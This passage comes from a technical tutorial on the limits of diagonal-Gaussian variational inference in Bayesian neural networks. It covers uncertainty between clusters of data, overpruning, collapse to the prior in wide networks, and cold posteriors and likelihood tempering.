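with N(0, 1) priors on w₁ and w₂ and everything else fixed. Then f(−1) is always 0, f(0) is w₁, and f(1) is 2w₁ + w₂. Suppose there are enough observations at x = 1 to reduce the standard deviation of f(1) to 0.1. Under the exact posterior, f(0) still has a standard deviation of 0.45, because w₁ can rise as long as w₂ falls by twice as much.

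Independent weights cannot compensate for each other, so the variance of f(1) is 4σ₁² + σ₂². Keeping the standard deviation of f(1) at 0.1 therefore requires σ₁, the standard deviation of f(0), to be at most 0.05. The diagonal Gaussian with the highest ELBO has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the gap, which is nine times too small, and 0.14 at x = 1, which is somewhat too large.

### A bound for one hidden layer

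Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that this limit holds for a whole class of networks. Take any fully connected network with one hidden ReLU layer and independent Gaussians over all its weights and biases. Let r be a point on the straight segment between two inputs p and q, and suppose that one of these conditions holds:

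- The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q are.
- The segment is parallel to one input axis and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q are.

Then

Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, it can be at most 0.14 at r. This bound depends only on the network and the shape of the Gaussian, so a better prior or optimiser cannot remove it.

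The points the bound covers depend on the position of the origin. With clusters at −1 and 2, it covers the points from −1 to 1 but not those from 1 to 2. Most people standardise the inputs to a mean of zero, which puts the origin between two clusters on a line.

The proof splits the variance of the output into two parts. The first is the variance due to the output weights, averaged over the weights of the first layer. For fixed first-layer weights, it is

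Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ)² + Var(b)

where aᵢ is the sum entering hidden unit i, wᵢ is the unit's output weight and b is the output bias. Each squared term is zero until the unit switches on and then rises as a parabola, so it is convex, meaning that it has no hump. Adding or averaging convex functions gives another convex function. The first part is therefore never larger at r than at whichever of p and q has the larger value. This step depends on the output weights being independent. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative at the data and leave a hump in the gap.

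The second part is the variance due to the first-layer weights. It is a sum over the hidden units, each contributing E[wᵢ]² Var(max(0, aᵢ)). These terms need not be convex. But along the segments in the theorem, the variance of aᵢ is smallest at the point nearest the origin or plane. Each unit's contribution therefore grows steadily in one direction from that point, and each value on that side is at least as large as the value at the mirror-image point on the other side. So each unit's contribution at r is no larger than the larger of its contributions at p and q. The larger one is at p for some units and at q for others, so the bound contains the sum of the two variances instead of their maximum.

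Foong and colleagues also checked that the fitting procedure was not the cause. Instead of using the ELBO, they trained a 50-unit network directly to match a variance curve with a hump in the middle. The network's variance was too low near the origin and too high further out.

### Deeper networks

The bound does not hold with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers and a diagonal Gaussian over its weights can match any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily closely over any closed and bounded region of inputs.

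The construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. The first unit outputs the desired mean, up to a constant, and its output weight is almost exactly 1. The second unit outputs the desired standard deviation, and its output weight has the distribution N(0, 1), so if the unit outputs 0.1 at the clusters and 0.5 in the gap, the prediction has those standard deviations. All the other weights have almost no variance.

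The construction fixes the mean and variance at each input but not how the outputs at different inputs vary together. A single random weight moves the whole curve, so each sampled function is the mean plus a multiple of the same hump-shaped function. Functions sampled from the exact posterior would have many different shapes.

The researchers then tested whether maximising the ELBO finds such a solution. They trained networks with up to ten hidden layers of 50 units on two clusters of two-dimensional points. They compared the results with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that Bayesian networks like these approach as they become infinitely wide. Exact inference in a Gaussian process is possible on small datasets. HMC agreed closely with the Gaussian process for one and two hidden layers, which supports using the Gaussian process as a stand-in for the networks' exact posterior.

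The Gaussian process's standard deviation was divided by the diagonal Gaussian's at 300 points along the line between the clusters, so a ratio of 1 would be ideal. In the gap the ratio was often about 10, meaning the diagonal Gaussian was overconfident. At the clusters it was somewhat below 1, meaning the diagonal Gaussian was underconfident. Adding layers did not help. A narrower prior reduced the overconfidence in the gap but increased the underconfidence at the data, especially in deep networks.

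Foong and colleagues also tested whether training on the ELBO preserves uncertainty between clusters that a network can express. They first trained a network with two hidden layers to match the mean and variance of a good reference, including its extra uncertainty in the gap between clusters. They then switched gradually to the ELBO and trained for another 100,000 steps, after which the extra uncertainty in the gap had disappeared.

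The form of the ELBO makes this unsurprising. The expected log-likelihood involves only the training points, so uncertainty elsewhere does not increase it. The KL term favours width in weight space, but the construction above needs almost every weight to have a very narrow distribution. Under an N(0, 1) prior, a weight with mean zero and standard deviation 0.001 has a KL divergence of 6.4 nats. A network with one input and two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,701 weights and biases, so if nearly all were that narrow, the KL term would be at least 17,000 nats. A solution with less uncertainty in the gap can therefore have a much higher ELBO.

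### The case for depth

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the diagonal shape matters much less in deep networks than people had assumed, because multiplying independent weights creates correlations. For example, if m₁ = v·u₁ and m₂ = v·u₂, with v, u₁ and u₂ independent, then m₁ and m₂ have covariance Var(v)E[u₁]E[u₂] because they share v. In a network without nonlinear units, the layers multiply into a single matrix. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with three or more layers of weights, every pair of entries in that matrix can be correlated.

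They also proved that three such layers can reproduce any matrix-variate Gaussian, which describes the correlations in a weight matrix with one covariance matrix for its rows and another for its columns. The result for nonlinear networks is weaker. Near any given input, a network with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative sums instead of setting them to zero, behaves like a linear one, and its effective weights can again all be correlated. The proof does not cover ordinary ReLU units or show that every pattern of correlations is possible.

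Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a diagonal Gaussian can match the whole predictive density at each input, not just the mean and variance that Foong and colleagues matched. The theorem assumes two hidden layers, the second arbitrarily wide, and mild conditions on the density and the activation function. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the required widths and narrow weight distributions may give a very low ELBO, and that the theorem does not show that variational fitting would find the solution.

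Their experiments address that point only indirectly. They ran HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights that separate two interlocking half-moons of points, and compared a diagonal Gaussian with a fully correlated one, both fitted to a single peak of the posterior. Ignoring correlations made the fit much worse with one hidden layer, but the difference shrank quickly as they added layers. However, they started each chain at the solution of a diagonal variational fit, so the chains explored regions that such a fit had already selected. The result shows that deep networks have peaks that a diagonal Gaussian describes well, but not that those peaks account for the posterior's uncertainty in a gap between clusters.

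In one collection of published scores on large image datasets, accuracy was similar with and without correlations between weights. But SWAG was less well calibrated on ImageNet without them. Its diagonal version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6 points on one network and 5.7 on another, compared with 2.0 and 2.8 for the version with low-rank correlations. Neither comparison provides much evidence about uncertainty between clusters of data, since the test images come from the same distribution as the training images.

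Farquhar and colleagues ran the gap test using the recipe above. With a diagonal Gaussian over the weights, a network with one hidden layer showed no extra uncertainty in the gap, and a network with three showed some, though less than HMC. This was a single training run at a temperature of 65, which they picked from a range of 0.1 to 100. The temperature sets the balance between the prior and the data, and the ordinary ELBO corresponds to a temperature of 1. A deep diagonal Gaussian can therefore become more uncertain in a gap, but this does not contradict the finding that the ordinary ELBO tends to prevent it.

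Both groups accept that diagonal Gaussians do badly in small regression networks, and both proved that two hidden layers remove the hard limit. They disagree about large networks, where nobody can compute the exact posterior's uncertainty between clusters of data to check who is right.

IVON might be an exception. Shen and colleagues report that it handles uncertainty between clusters well, but they developed the method and illustrate this with a single plot, so the evidence is weak. The bound for one hidden ReLU layer applies to IVON too, so such a network cannot have wide uncertainty in a gap around the origin, however it is trained. In other networks, IVON's slowly changing variances may preserve some uncertainty that fully maximising the ELBO would remove, but this is speculation. Anyone who needs this property can check for it by running the gap test on a small version of their own network.

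### Gaussians with correlations

The direct remedy is to model the correlations between weights, and those in the last layer may matter most. In their workshop paper, Foong and colleagues trained a ReLU network normally, kept its first-layer weights fixed, and computed the exact Gaussian posterior of the output weights, including their correlations. The uncertainty rose between the clusters, but it did not when they fitted independent Gaussians to the output weights instead.

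Here is the number of values that each kind of Gaussian needs for a layer with 1,200 inputs and 1,200 outputs, ignoring biases:

| Distribution over the weights | Values to store |
| --- | --- |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 2.9 million |
| Low-rank product, rank 15 | 72,000 |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | 2.9 million |
| Full covariance | 1 trillion |

One method fits a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights. With 1,200 units feeding one output, a full covariance matrix has about 720,000 distinct values, few enough to handle easily. With ten classes and correlations between all the output weights, it has 72 million. The method treats the earlier layers' weights as fixed, so it depends on the features those layers have learned.

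**Low-rank products.** *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* writes a weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A and B are thin matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Two weights in the same row of W share a row of A, and two in the same column share a row of B, so they are generally correlated. This reduces storage, but the network can no longer represent weight matrices whose rank exceeds the number of columns in A and B. The method does not guarantee better intervals, as the air-pollution forecasts described earlier showed.

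Matrix-variate Gaussians need no more storage than diagonal Gaussians but take more computation. For a layer with K inputs and K outputs, the time for a forward pass grows as K³ instead of K². Farquhar and colleagues note that even efficient versions take more than twice as long per epoch. If the last layer has a single output, a matrix-variate Gaussian over its weights has a full covariance, so it can represent high uncertainty between clusters.

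A Gaussian with a full covariance over all the weights is practical only for tiny networks, and it is hard to train. Foong and colleagues compared it with the diagonal Gaussian on ordinary test splits of nine small regression datasets, using one hidden ReLU layer for both. The full covariance had a worse likelihood on eight datasets and tied on the ninth. The linearised Laplace approximation with a full covariance avoided this problem, and its error bars widened in the gap between clusters. It worked with smooth tanh units, but with ReLU units its error bars jumped abruptly because the derivative of a ReLU is discontinuous.

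VIKING, described earlier, is another way to correlate all the weights.

### Noticing the failure in high dimensions

With many inputs, nobody can plot the whole function, and the theorem becomes weak. For a box centred on the origin, it guarantees only that the variance at any point inside is no more than the sum of the variances at the corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so even a network with one hidden layer could be much more uncertain inside the box than at any corner. Farquhar and colleagues use this to argue that the problem may become less serious in high dimensions. They also point out that the theorem is about a classifier's logits, not its decisions.

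Real data often vary mainly along a few directions, however, and then some inputs do lie between others. Foong and colleagues studied a dataset about ship engines with 14 inputs, in which most of the variation is along a single direction. Each method started with five labelled examples and chose 50 more, always taking the one it was most uncertain about. These are the final test errors, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1:

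| Method and choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Diagonal Gaussian, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Diagonal Gaussian, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

In a network with one hidden layer, choosing training examples by the diagonal Gaussian's uncertainty gave far worse results than choosing them at random. The method repeatedly selected examples far from the average of the data and missed whole clusters near it. At the end, uncertainty was lowest for central clusters that had never been sampled and highest for outer clusters that had been sampled heavily. With four hidden layers, the method did about as well as random choice, whereas choosing by uncertainty cut a Gaussian process's error by a factor of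 about three.

You can easily check for this pattern by plotting the epistemic standard deviation for each unlabelled input against its distance from the average input. If the network is most confident near the centre even though few training examples lie there, its uncertainty reflects the geometry of the Gaussian rather than the location of the data.

A second check works on any table of numbers. Foong and colleagues sorted the examples by one input, held out the middle third for testing, trained on the outer two thirds, and repeated this for every input. They compared the results with those on ordinary random splits. The table gives the NLL, which can be negative for continuous outputs. All the networks have one hidden layer, with ReLU units except for the Laplace approximation, which uses tanh:

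| Method | Building energy, random split | Building energy, middle held out | Ship engines, random split | Ship engines, middle held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point network | 1.02 | 67.8 | −5.75 | 885.5 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.75 | 42.4 | −6.04 | 1,961.5 |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | 1.42 | 16.4 | −3.82 | 2.0 |
| Linearised Laplace, full covariance | 0.82 | 6.5 | −6.40 | 15.7 |

The diagonal Gaussian did well on random splits but failed on the ship-engine data when the middle was missing. Its NLL there was 1,961, which corresponds to errors of about 63 predicted standard deviations. The full-covariance methods did far better, though the Laplace approximation still failed seriously, with a loss of more than 20 nats per example. On the other seven datasets, the diagonal Gaussian and the Laplace approximation did about equally well. Many gaps are therefore harmless, because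 the network interpolates correctly across them.

For images and text, the equivalent test is to hold out a group that lies between others in some known respect, such as the middle years of an archive or the middle doses in a drug trial, and see whether the network's uncertainty rises along with its errors. Sorting by a single pixel or word makes little sense for such data.

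## Wide networks that fall back on the prior, and the temperature setting

The failures described so far mostly made the diagonal Gaussian too confident about inputs the training data do not cover. In large networks it can also be far too uncertain about inputs just like the training data, because the KL term grows with the number of weights even when the amount of data stays the same.

In a network of a million weights, a weight with the distribution N(0.5, 0.1²) has a KL divergence of 1.93 nats from an N(0, 1) prior. On 60,000 ten-class examples, even a perfect fit raises the log-likelihood by only 138,000 nats over guessing evenly, which equals the total KL divergence of about 72,000 such weights, or 7% of the network. Spread evenly over all the weights, the gain is 0.138 nats each, enough to move a weight's mean from 0 to 0.53 if its standard deviation stayed at 1, or to narrow its standard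 deviation from 1 to 0.66 if its mean stayed at 0. The Gaussians that maximise the ELBO must therefore leave most weights close to the prior.

A narrower prior only shifts the KL penalty to weights whose means are far from zero. Under an N(0, 0.1²) prior, a weight with posterior N(0, 0.1²) adds nothing to the KL divergence, but one with posterior N(0.5, 0.1²) adds 12.5 nats. Having many training examples per weight does help. Shen and colleagues' largest GPT-2 had about 63 training tokens for every weight, whereas most image classifiers have far more weights than training images.

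### Hidden units that switch off

In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) examined a trained network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units that predicted Boston house prices from 13 inputs. In 39 of the units, the fitted distribution for the output weight was concentrated near zero and the distributions for all the incoming weights had returned to the prior, so only the other 11 units still affected the predictions.

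The KL term favours this outcome. Under an N(0, 1) prior, the fit can silence a unit by narrowing its output weight to, say, N(0, 0.01²), which adds 4.1 nats to the KL term. The unit's 13 input weights and its bias then no longer affect the likelihood, so they return to the prior and add nothing. Keeping those 14 values at a useful N(0.5, 0.1²) would add 27 nats. Leaving the output weight at the prior too would avoid the 4.1 nats, but the unit would then add noise to every prediction.

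During training, the likelihood of the training data rose and then fell. Overfitting would have lowered only the likelihood of the test data, so this was underfitting.

Trippe and Turner also ruled out a badly specified model and bad starting values as the cause. They drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, generated data from the network, and started the fit at the true weights with very small variances. Units still switched off as the variances grew, more with 5 data points than with 100. The sampled functions had only a few steps, one for each remaining tanh unit. With so little data, most output weights should have had very wide distributions, but the fit gave them narrow ones around zero.

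A network can't silence its units this way if every weight has the same fixed variance. Trippe and Turner compared fixed and learned variances on six small regression datasets, and fixed variances gave a better test likelihood on four. Most of the differences were tiny. The largest was on the yacht data, where the log-likelihood per example was −0.70 (standard error 0.08) with fixed variances and −1.00 (standard error 0.10) with learned ones. Overpruning, as they call it, therefore does some harm, but there is little evidence that it does much.

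They also think it explains why Blundell and colleagues could delete 98% of the weights in their digit network, and see this as a defect of variational fitting. I'm less sure, because that network had a lower error than one trained the ordinary way. A better example of the defect is the version with a single Gaussian prior, which got worse as its hidden layers grew.

### The limit of infinite width

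Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the problem becomes total in some very wide networks. As the width goes to infinity, the predictions of the best diagonal Gaussian become identical to those of the prior. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth under these conditions:

- The activation function is odd, meaning that φ(−a) = −φ(a), and its slope is bounded. Tanh qualifies, and an extended version of the theorem covers the sigmoid.
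- The likelihood is Gaussian with a fixed noise variance.
- The dataset stays the same as the network grows.
- The weights have N(0, 1) priors, and every layer after the first divides its sums by √M, where M is the width. This keeps the prior's outputs at the same scale for every width.

The proof starts from the budget argument. The prior is a diagonal Gaussian with a KL term of zero, so the best diagonal Gaussian has an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its KL term therefore can't exceed its improvement in expected log-likelihood over the prior, which has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the width.

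The next step shows that a fixed KL term has less and less effect on the output of a wider network. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the average output satisfies

|E[f(x)]| ≤ ⅔ · √((1 + x²)/M) · KL

If the KL term is 10 nats and x = 1, the average output can differ from the prior's average of zero by at most 0.94 with 100 hidden units, 0.094 with 10,000 and 0.0094 with a million. A similar bound applies to the variance. With a Gaussian likelihood, the improvement in fit depends only on the output's mean and variance at the data points. Both approach their prior values as the network widens, so the improvement shrinks to zero, and so does the KL term.

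Coker and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size. With N training examples and L hidden layers, the width has to be much larger than N^(L+1), so a network with one hidden layer and 1,000 examples would need far more than a million units. In their experiments, though, the effect appeared at much smaller widths. With two observations at −1 and +1 and a width of about 1,000, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's, although the exact posterior of such a network does fit the data. On two real regression datasets and several synthetic ones, the error of tanh networks rose with width.

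The theorem fails for ReLU, which is not an odd function. Shifting the mean of each of the M output weights by 1/√M adds ½ · M · (1/M) = 0.5 nats to the KL divergence from the prior, whatever the width. With an odd activation this shift has no effect, because the hidden units average zero under the prior. ReLU units have a positive average that depends on the input, so the shift changes the predicted function. Coker and colleagues built a dataset that such a shift fits well, and a ReLU network about four million units wide learned it. On their other datasets ReLU networks also fitted worse as they got wider, but it was unclear whether they were returning to the prior.

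These results concern the Gaussian with the highest ELBO, and training may stop well short of it. Shen and colleagues trained a network with 11 million weights on CIFAR-100's 50,000 images, a budget of only 0.02 nats per weight. It still classified well, probably because IVON's variances change too slowly to reach the widths that the ELBO favours.

### Too much variance along the data

In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in linear regression, where they could compute everything exactly. There, the diagonal Gaussian has the right mean but the wrong variances.

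Suppose a model has two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, with a prior variance and a noise variance of 1. All ten training inputs have length 1 and point in the direction (1, 1)/√2. The exact posterior has a precision of 1 + 10 = 11 along that direction, so its variance there is 1/11 = 0.091. The data give no information about the perpendicular direction, so the variance there is still 1.

The best diagonal Gaussian gives each weight the harmonic mean of these exact variances, weighted by how much each direction overlaps with that weight's axis. Here the overlaps are one half each:

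1/σ² = ½ · (1/0.091) + ½ · (1/1) = 6

Both weights have a variance of 0.167, and so does the prediction at every input of length 1. This variance is 1.8 times too large for inputs along the direction of the data and six times too small for inputs perpendicular to it.

With more weights and the same ten inputs of length 1, the single direction that the data inform has less effect on each weight's fitted variance σ². If each input is spread evenly over 1,024 weights, the overlap is 1/1,024 and 1/σ² = 1 + 10/1,024. The fitted variance along the data is then 0.990, close to the prior variance of 1, while the exact value is still 0.091.

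Odgers and colleagues proved that if one divides the fitted variance by the exact variance in each principal direction of the exact posterior, the ratios average 1. In the two-weight case they are 1.83 and 0.17. They also proved that if the prior is equally wide in every direction, the diagonal Gaussian's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact one. This is consistent with the usual finding that diagonal Gaussians are too narrow, because the fitted variance is too small when averaged over all directions but too large in the directions where training inputs are concentrated.

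The proof in their appendix that the fitted variance returns all the way to the prior requires the inputs to keep a bounded length as the number of weights P grows, because it holds the exact variance along the data fixed. But in the setting they describe, every entry of an input equals the same random number, so the length grows as √P. If each entry stays at 0.71, as in the two-weight case, the fitted variance of each weight is 0.167 for any P and never returns to the prior. The exact variance along the data falls to 0.0002 at 1,024 weights, so the fitted variance is still about 850 times too large. Bounded length is the better model of Coker and colleagues' networks, in which each layer divides by √M.

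Odgers and colleagues then tested less artificial models, starting with a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions fitted to a one-dimensional curve. The diagonal Gaussian's intervals matched the exact ones with 16 functions but were much too wide with 1,024, although the exact posterior hardly changed. They also used IVON to train two networks, each with two hidden layers, on points from a sine wave. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the one with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16. This fits the theory, but they compared only one pair of networks and had no exact posterior to check the intervals against.

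### Tempered likelihoods and cold posteriors

The obvious remedy is to give the data more weight. There are two ways to do this, and both use a temperature T below 1. (It has nothing to do with the temperature that rescales a trained classifier's logits.)

Tempering the likelihood replaces p(D | w) with p(D | w)^(1/T) and leaves the prior unchanged. In variational fitting, this is the same as multiplying the KL term by T. A cold posterior, with T < 1, also raises the prior to the power 1/T. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, cooling the posterior multiplies every variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. Tempering only the likelihood with T < 1 also reduces the variances, but it moves the mean towards the least-squares fit because the prior counts for less.

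The table continues the example with ten inputs. I chose each T so that the diagonal Gaussian has the correct variance along the data. I give the mean as a fraction of the least-squares solution.

| Weights | Fit | T | Mean | Variance along the data | Variance across the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Exact posterior | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 2 | Diagonal | 1 | 0.909 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
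| 2 | Diagonal, cold | 0.55 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 2 | Diagonal, tempered | 0.50 | 0.952 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1,024 | Exact posterior | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 1,024 | Diagonal | 1 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1,024 | Diagonal, cold | 0.092 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1,024 | Diagonal, tempered | 0.00098 | 0.9999 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

With 1,024 weights, tempering has to be so strong that the prior no longer affects the mean. Odgers and colleagues therefore prefer cooling for matching the exact posterior's predictions, but they would still temper if the likelihood or the prior were misspecified.

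Tempered likelihoods and cold posteriors are easy to confuse in code. In Bayes by Backprop, multiplying the KL term by T tempers the likelihood, and multiplying the prior's variance by T as well gives a cold posterior. For this reason, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, call the two practically equivalent for anyone who also searches over many prior variances. In IVON, raising the effective sample size λ from N to N/T gives a cold posterior if the weight decay δ stays the same, and tempers the likelihood if δ is also multiplied by T.

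### The cold-posterior debate

Practitioners were scaling down the KL term before anyone had a good explanation for doing so. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) collected earlier variational papers that had multiplied the term by factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and wrote that they knew of no published deep network that worked well at T = 1.

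Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posterior with a relative of SGLD, without a Gaussian approximation. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Accuracy and NLL both improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and the advantage lasted down to T = 0.0001. For a classifier of film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering T should not help if the posterior is correct, since T = 0.01 amounts to counting each example a hundred times. They questioned the value of more accurate approximations if the exact posterior predicts badly.

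Several explanations followed, and Noci and colleagues tested three of them separately:

- Curation. The makers of image datasets discard pictures whose labels are in dispute. If an image gets in only when S people independently choose the same label, the right likelihood is the usual one raised to the power S, which is tempering with T of about 1/S. Noci and colleagues could produce a cold-posterior effect by curating data artificially, but they found none in a real curated dataset.
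- Augmentation. Training on randomly altered copies of each image breaks the assumptions behind the likelihood. Turning augmentation off removed the effect on CIFAR-10, as it had in Izmailov and colleagues' reruns. But Wenzel and colleagues' film-review model showed the effect without any augmentation.
- A bad prior. The prior matters more when there are fewer examples, so a bad prior should make the effect stronger on small random subsets of the data. Curation predicts the same best T at every size. The results of this test pointed to the prior.

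Each cause alone was enough to produce the effect, so Noci and colleagues expect no single fix. The effect also does not require inaccurate sampling. Noci and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in Gaussian process regression, where inference is exact, when the model overestimated the noise. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the effect can appear only when the ordinary posterior underfits, a condition that covers many of these cases. It also shows that the sharpened posterior is itself a proper Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior.

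A diagonal Gaussian can also predict better with T below 1 because it is too wide along the data. This happened in the linear regression example, where the model and the prior were both correct and the data had no altered copies. A low best temperature for a diagonal Gaussian is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the prior.

The newest experiments fit this account. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) varied T from 1 to 0.0000001 on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, without adding altered copies of the training images. Bayes by Backprop and IVON did clearly better at low temperatures. Ensembles trained with a term that pushes the networks' weights apart were almost insensitive to T. Switching between Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors made little difference to any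 method.

Bayes by Backprop and IVON were also the weakest methods overall, even at their best temperatures. I would not read much into IVON's ranking, because the researchers searched over learning rates and batch sizes but not over its starting curvature, which had a large effect in Shen and colleagues' experiments. They also kept each prior's width fixed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how wide a prior should be.

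### How the temperature should depend on size

If the trouble comes from having too many weights per example, T should depend on that ratio. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, multiply the expected log-likelihood by κ = D/N, where D is the number of weights and N the number of training examples, which is tempering with T = N/D. In the budget at the start of this section, κ would be 16.7, which would raise the largest possible gain in fit from 138,000 nats to 2.3 million, or 2.30 nats per weight.

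Their Gaussian is simpler than a diagonal one because all the weights share one variance, which they derived for a linear model on D random features. With N = 20 examples, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and features scaled to a length of about 1, the ordinary ELBO gives a variance of 0.34 when D is 1,024 and 0.998 when D is a million. Setting κ = D/N gives 0.0099 for any D.

When a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary ELBO gave 28.6% accuracy and the reweighted one gave 87.3%.

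Harvey and colleagues mainly wanted to learn the prior's variance during training, which had failed for Blundell and colleagues. It worked with the reweighted objective. Ordinary training needed an 88-hour grid search to choose the regularisation strengths, while their method reached comparable accuracy in under three hours without a validation set. But the intervals far from the data were still too narrow. They expect the method to work with a separate variance for every weight but did not test it.

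Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out what tempering can recover in a very wide network. Their network has one hidden layer of M units and no activation function, so its output involves products of random weights but is still linear in the input. The prior keeps the output's scale the same at every width, as in Coker and colleagues' theorem.

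They first proved an exact form of overpruning. In the best diagonal Gaussian, at most one hidden unit has weights with nonzero means. Without tempering, even that unit's weight means become zero once the network is wide enough, and the required width can be very small. It is 8 hidden units for 40 observations with a noise variance of 20, two standardised and uncorrelated inputs, and a least-squares slope vector of length 2.

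They then let the temperature fall with the width as T = τ/M^c, with τ and c constant. The predictive mean starts to move when T is of order 1/√M, because shifting it by a given amount adds to the KL term in proportion to √M, while the gain in likelihood does not depend on M. The predictive variance stays at its prior value until T is of order 1/M, because it is a sum of small contributions from all M units, and the data affect each unit's variance by a relative amount of order 1/(MT).

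The table gives the limits that they derived for one simulated dataset, with τ tuned to match the exact mean at c = ½ and the exact variance at c = 1:

| Temperature | Mean prediction | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior, for comparison | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| T = 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| c = ½ | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| c = ¾ | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| c = 1 | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| c = 5/4 | 2.05 | 0 |

No choice of τ and c recovers both the mean and the variance. When the variance is right, the mean overshoots to 2.05, the least-squares prediction with no prior. In the example with the slope vector of length 2, a network of 1,000 units would need T = 0.045 for the right mean and T = 0.0026 for the right variance.

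Harvey and colleagues' rule sets c = 1. In this model it gives the least-squares mean, and with 40 observations and two inputs the variance is 0.41 instead of 0.25. With plenty of data, the least-squares mean is close to the exact one and the overshoot is harmless, but with little data the overshoot amounts to overfitting.

These results cover only linear networks and the best possible fit, which gradient descent may not find. Nobody has worked out what a cold posterior would do in the same limit. Cooling kept the mean correct in linear regression, but there the diagonal Gaussian already had the right mean, which it loses in a wide network.

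### Penalising functions instead of weights

Another remedy is to measure the KL divergence between the fitted and prior distributions over functions instead of weights, because most of the divergence over weights comes from details that have little effect on the network's output. If both distributions over functions come from distributions over weights, this change never increases the KL penalty.

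Zhang and Randrianarisoa point out that this guarantee disappears if the user specifies the prior directly over functions, for example as a Gaussian process, and the divergence can then be infinite. More recent versions modify the divergence to keep it finite. Odgers and colleagues add that in linear regression each setting of the weights gives a different function, so the divergence over functions equals the divergence over weights, and switching to it brings no benefit. The switch addresses redundancy among the weights, but the excess variance along the data in their example has a different source.

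### Choosing a temperature

It makes sense to start at T = 1 and lower the temperature if the training log shows the weights going back to the prior. A few training runs with T spaced by factors of three or ten should be enough to find a good range. A reasonable guess for its lower end is N/D, which is about 0.005 for 50,000 images and 11 million weights.

Validation NLL is a better guide than accuracy for choosing settings, because accuracy can stay the same while the probabilities get much worse. Cheng and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy and attribute sudden spikes in the NLL of their Laplace approximation to this. They recommend tuning T before comparing simple priors.

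If the means already fit well and only the spread is wrong, the variances can be rescaled without retraining. Multiplying every fitted variance by T gives the cold posterior exactly in linear regression, and Cong and colleagues rescaled the variances of their language models in the same way at test time. But rescaling cannot help a network whose means have gone back to the prior.

For data like the training data, setting the temperature too low is safer than setting it too high. In Odgers and colleagues' example with 1,024 weights, the diagonal Gaussian at T = 1 had a far worse NLL than the single most probable setting of the weights, which the fit approaches as T goes to zero. The exact variance was much closer to zero than to the prior's.

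Unfamiliar data require a higher temperature. In the two-weight example, T = 0.55 gives the right variance along the data, but T = 6 is needed across them. With 1,024 weights, the two values are 0.092 and 1.01. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on real regression data. The temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 for ordinary test data and always higher for out-of-distribution (OOD) data, often above 1. They made the OOD sets by sorting the examples on one input and holding out a part.

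In a linear model, multiplying all the variances by the same number does not change which inputs have the highest epistemic variance, so a detector that only ranks inputs would lose nothing from cooling. But intervals on shifted data would be too narrow. A user who needs those intervals could tune a second variance factor on held-out data with a similar shift and apply it when inputs look unfamiliar, though none of these studies tried that.
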